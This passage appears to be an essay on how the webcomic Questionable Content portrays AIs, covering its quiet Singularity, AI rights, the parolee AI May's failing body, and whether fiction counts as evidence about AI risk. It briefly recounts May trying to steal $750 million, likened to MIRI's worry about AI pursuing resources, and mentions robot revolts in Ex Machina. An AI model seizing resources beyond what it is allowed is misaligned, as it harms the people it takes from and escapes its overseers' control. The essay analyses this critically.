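Few of the comic's other AIs are nearly as powerful as Yay. Most need jobs and working bodies, and some have more reason to fear employers and parole officers than humans have to fear these AIs.

### A quiet Singularity

The reviewer at Skiffy & Fanty writes that the world of *Questionable Content* has been through "a fairly low-key and very soft Singularity". AI became much smarter than humans, though no wiser, and it generally likes them and wants to be friends. People went on drinking coffee and worrying about their relationships. One reader recalls that the characters have a conversation about why nobody is excited.

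This premise is unusual. Bell (2025), in *Our Children, Our Gods*, is bored by yet another AI saviour or destroyer that passes for serious social commentary. Jacques's AIs are mostly neither, apart from Yay, who has a little of both. Others have jobs such as testing sex toys or working the till in a convenience store.

Jacques's own account of how the comic's AIs arose is hard to establish. He placed an essay among the strips in which Momo chooses a new body. A reader in the *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* thread thought it implied that AIs choose what to do once they become sentient, and perhaps get a free body then. The reader was paraphrasing cautiously from memory, so the comment is weak evidence.

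As one poster in AlliedToasters' thread remembered the story, the AIs just woke up one day and "started asking for champagne". The poster, who had worked on models of the brain, found this fairly plausible. Only a tiny part of a human brain is involved in thinking about its own thinking, so self-awareness might be a small addition to a system that already does much else. Even if that is right, it would explain why the AIs woke up but not why they were friendly.

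Nobody in the comic understands how AI minds arise, but another poster, awgiedawgie, recalled that people can repeat the process. New AIs differ so much that a matching service pairs companion AIs with compatible humans. The characters do not seem to mind that engineers can keep making new AIs without knowing why the earlier ones turned out so well, though MIRI would find this alarming.

### Property, tenants or workers

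Critics and fans disagree about what rights these AIs have. Skiffy & Fanty's reviewer calls AIs "something of a feared and oppressed minority" and says AnthroPCs are "explicitly property", although some other AIs seem to have civil rights. Fanlore says intelligent robots have human rights and jobs.

The anthropologist Rebecca Gibson's view in *Desire in the Age of Robots and AI* (2020) is closer to Fanlore's. She finds that Jacques handles the differences between robots and humans in ways that "address people as people, regardless of their organo-metallic content". His AIs have choice and autonomy, and those with jobs work to stay independent or to earn their own money. She grants that they are not complete equals, and mentions the plots about AIs who can't afford the bodies they want, but thinks that humans mostly treat them well.

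Gibson discusses the comic at the end of a book that is mostly about *Blade Runner* and the novel it is based on, in which humans make androids to do the work they do not want to do. In the same chapter, Gibson discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which sex robots revolt, and warns that people who give a machine emotions may forget that rage, hatred and the will to survive are emotions too. Almost any robot with a wage and time off would seem well treated compared with the robots in these stories.

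Fans have tried to reconcile the two pictures. One compared the bond between a human and an AnthroPC to a contract between landlord and tenant, with a good deal of owner and pet mixed in. Another inferred from a character's questions that AIs had gained equal rights while the comic was running. Marten said the change made no difference to him and Pintsize. The other AnthroPCs were happy where they were, so they may have seen no point in announcing that they were now free to leave.

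This is a sensible reconstruction, but it makes the early strips look worse. If Marten once owned Pintsize, Marten could presumably have wiped Pintsize's memory with a hard reset, which the first fan likened to a lobotomy. Pintsize's pranks also tend to end with somebody taking him apart or stuffing him with birdseed, which is less funny if he is someone's property than if he is just an indestructible pest.

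Equal rights would also leave large differences in wealth and power. Station owns a small but very valuable share of the company that built him. At Cubetown, a research institute off Nova Scotia where some of the cast later move, the Director is an AI with a human deputy. Momo needed a human friend's money to get a humanlike body, while May had a criminal record and no rich friend.

### May's body

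May, Roko's main case at the nonprofit, started out as a danger to the public. According to Questionable Content Wiki, she went to Robot Jail for trying to steal $750 million to buy a fighter jet to live in. Her crime is a small, silly version of what MIRI predicts, because she wanted the money only as a means to become a jet, and almost any expensive goal would have given her the same reason to steal. The authorities caught her, presumably because she was no cleverer than they were, whereas MIRI is worried about an AI that nobody could catch.

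After that, May was the one in danger. While still a prisoner, she worked as a holographic companion in a trial of augmented-reality glasses. An algorithm dressed her as a maid, which she hated. Dale, a video game enthusiast, was the fifteenth person she had appeared to and the first to accept her. He could have reported her for her bad attitude, and she became much more cooperative when she realized he would not. Her work looks a lot like prison labour in which the customer also supervises the prisoner.

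On her release, May got a cheap parole body, the "AnthroPC Reformchassis female model 811a". In #2721, *Intolerance*, she learned that the manager of a clothes shop did not hire robots. If AIs already had equal rights by then, either the law did not cover hiring or the manager was not worried about breaking it. May eventually became a cashier.

Around #3168, *The Uncanny Abyss*, May's arm fell off, and on her way to retrieve it she tripped and sliced half the skin off her face. She went to see her parole officer with a paper bag over her head, but the officer had no medical care to offer. Momo suggested Faye and Bubbles, who were then working at Corpse Witch's illegal fighting ring. Bubbles was reluctant but decided that Faye could use the practice in repairing faces, so May got her medical care at the ring, over Corpse Witch's objections.

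Roko later took May to a body shop, where a technician called her body a "wreck", and to another meeting with her parole officer. Accounts differ about who then refused to replace the body. A reader in the thread *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* says that May's only chance was a charity, which laughed Roko out for suggesting that it do better. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, Roko negotiated with the person who assigns bodies, hoping the government would provide a better one. The wiki's version seems to fit a parole body better, but in both accounts May did not get her replacement.

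Readers in the thread also argued about whether May was asking for a luxury. Momo's first choice of humanlike body would have required a $30,000 loan, and the one she settled on seems to have cost more. One poster compared May to an ex-prisoner who is given an old car and demands a new one, while people with no record take the bus. Another replied that she only wanted a car whose wheels did not keep falling off. This seems fair, since her leg sometimes came off for no reason. But the first poster had also asked why May could not have a sturdy little body like that of Pintsize, who can survive a kick across the room. The only answer was that she would probably have been given a worn-out one, which is an objection to the people handing out bodies more than to the idea of giving her a small one.

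Roko then got help from John Ellicott-Chatham, a billionaire whom May calls "the god of AI". He decided to propose a law to give every AI socialized body care. The poster who objected to Roko's campaign had said that it would be sensible to fight over the lack of a robot version of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Ellicott-Chatham's plan was close to a robot Medicaid, and much fairer than a special deal for one ex-convict.

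May would have to wait indefinitely for the law to help her. When Roko and Beepatrice told her this, between #4304, *File, Unfortunately, Found*, and #4308, *Coming To A Head*, she ranted until her diaphragm failed and she lost her voice. Bubbles said that a replacement part for such an old body would be almost impossible to find. Roko suggested a fundraiser, which May had been reluctant to consider. The fundraiser raised the money she needed, though Momo had to persuade her that she deserved it.

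May got her new body through private generosity, which she and Roko thought nobody should have to rely on. The Questionable Content Wiki reports that soon afterwards she propositioned Sven, a man she had slept with before. He turned her down because he had donated towards the body and wasn't sure what that meant morally.

May's troubles come mostly from institutions that can punish an AI but provide little for her afterwards. Nobody in this story sets out to hurt her. The parole officer has no way to help, the officials have a cheap model to hand out, and Ellicott-Chatham wants to do right by everyone at once. Other AIs have worse enemies, including some who are AIs themselves, like Corpse Witch, who stole Bubbles's memories.

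Treating AIs badly could also be dangerous for humans, if Gibson is right that a machine with emotions may be capable of rage. An AI with May's temper and Yay's abilities could do serious harm if it were mistreated, which would be a good reason to improve the parole system. But the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe does not depend on AIs resenting humans, so treating them kindly would not be enough to answer it.

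### Fiction as evidence

The AIs in Jacques's comic are friendly, but he doesn't show how anyone made them that way. MIRI considers making AIs friendly the hardest part of the problem. A reader who finds the comic reassuring is relying on an assumption that Jacques needed to write a comedy about robots.

Yudkowsky made this objection more generally in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, as if these were historical cases to learn from. A forecaster has to consider many possible futures and their likelihoods, while a storyteller picks one and adds details that make it more vivid but less likely to come true. Storytellers also avoid some futures altogether. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films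 do not show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, since this would not be much fun to watch. Jacques has an even stronger reason to avoid that ending, because he needs living characters to continue a comic that runs five strips a week.

The objection applies equally to *The Terminator*. Skynet is no more evidence that AI will be dangerous than Faye and Bubbles's happy relationship is evidence that it will be safe. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since *The Terminator* was one of his own examples. This is a good answer to someone whose fear of AI comes from films, but it does not rebut MIRI's argument, which starts from claims about training and goals and does not depend on fiction.

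A better defence of the comic is that fiction can raise a question without predicting anything. Gibson uses science fiction partly to ask about people's responsibilities towards "the new life forms we may soon engender", a question she thinks scholars do not always ask. The comic raises the question of what people would owe an AI like May, and the answer does not depend on how likely such an AI is.

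In one discussion of such questions, a reader of the comic brought up the holographic Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, who wants rights and a life of his own. The reader imagined a company that ships 500 such doctors, 450 of whom quit within six months to become opera singers. The company could make thousands more to get the few who want to practise medicine, but that would flood the market for human opera singers. The reader concluded that the only ethical and practical course was not to make human-level sentient AIs, at least not in significant numbers. Another reader suggested building a robot surgeon that knows all of medicine but cannot appreciate opera.

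The second proposal is attractive, but it assumes that makers can decide what their machines will care about. In Jacques's world they evidently cannot, given Roko's trouble with bread. These readers could learn something from the example without believing that singing holograms were on the way.

In his essay, Yudkowsky also worried that people who use a story only as a starting point tend to stay close to it, even when they know it is made up. This is a problem in May's case. She wants a job, some privacy, sex and a body that doesn't fall apart, so readers can work out what she is owed by thinking of a human ex-prisoner. A real AI might run as many copies and have no attachment to any one body. Its interests, if it had any, could be very unlike May's, and sympathy for her would then be a poor guide to them.

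May's story might not be mainly about AI. A reader in the *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* thread thought Jacques wrote about AIs because he dislikes direct comparisons, and that his point was simply that society mistreats ex-convicts. Other fans have debated whether prejudice against robots in the strip stands for racism or could just as well stand for ableism. The more the robots stand for humans, the more the comic is about prisons, health care and prejudice rather than machines.

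### Does the world make sense?

Some readers complain that the comic's world stops making sense as soon as anyone thinks about it. Its people have lived through a Singularity, yet most lead ordinary middle-class Western lives. One critic felt that the occasional strips about robot civil rights clashed with the light comedy and raised more questions than they answered. Another asked how intelligent a machine has to be to count as sentient, and how the comic's robots feel about operating the robotic arms in a car or robot factory.

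A defender answered that Jacques had never set out to write a big story about life after the Singularity, and that by the same standards the newspaper strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, about a boy and his imaginary tiger, would be a depressing story about a mentally ill child whom nobody will help. A critic replied that the tiger is the whole point of *Calvin and Hobbes* and connects its fantasy with its everyday life, whereas Jacques's robots and his relationship drama work against each other. That criticism was reasonable for some early storylines but fits May's less well, because her failing body is both the science fiction and the everyday problem.

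The defender was guessing at Jacques's intentions for the strip. There appears to be no record of Jacques commenting publicly on generative AI or similar systems between 2022 and 2026, and his characters' opinions can't be taken as his own.

If the defender is right, the comic can still be a good comedy, but its quiet Singularity is no evidence that a real one would be quiet, because Jacques left out most of the upheaval to write about something else. This omission weakens May's story much less, since that story depends only on an AI having a broken body and nobody being responsible for fixing it.
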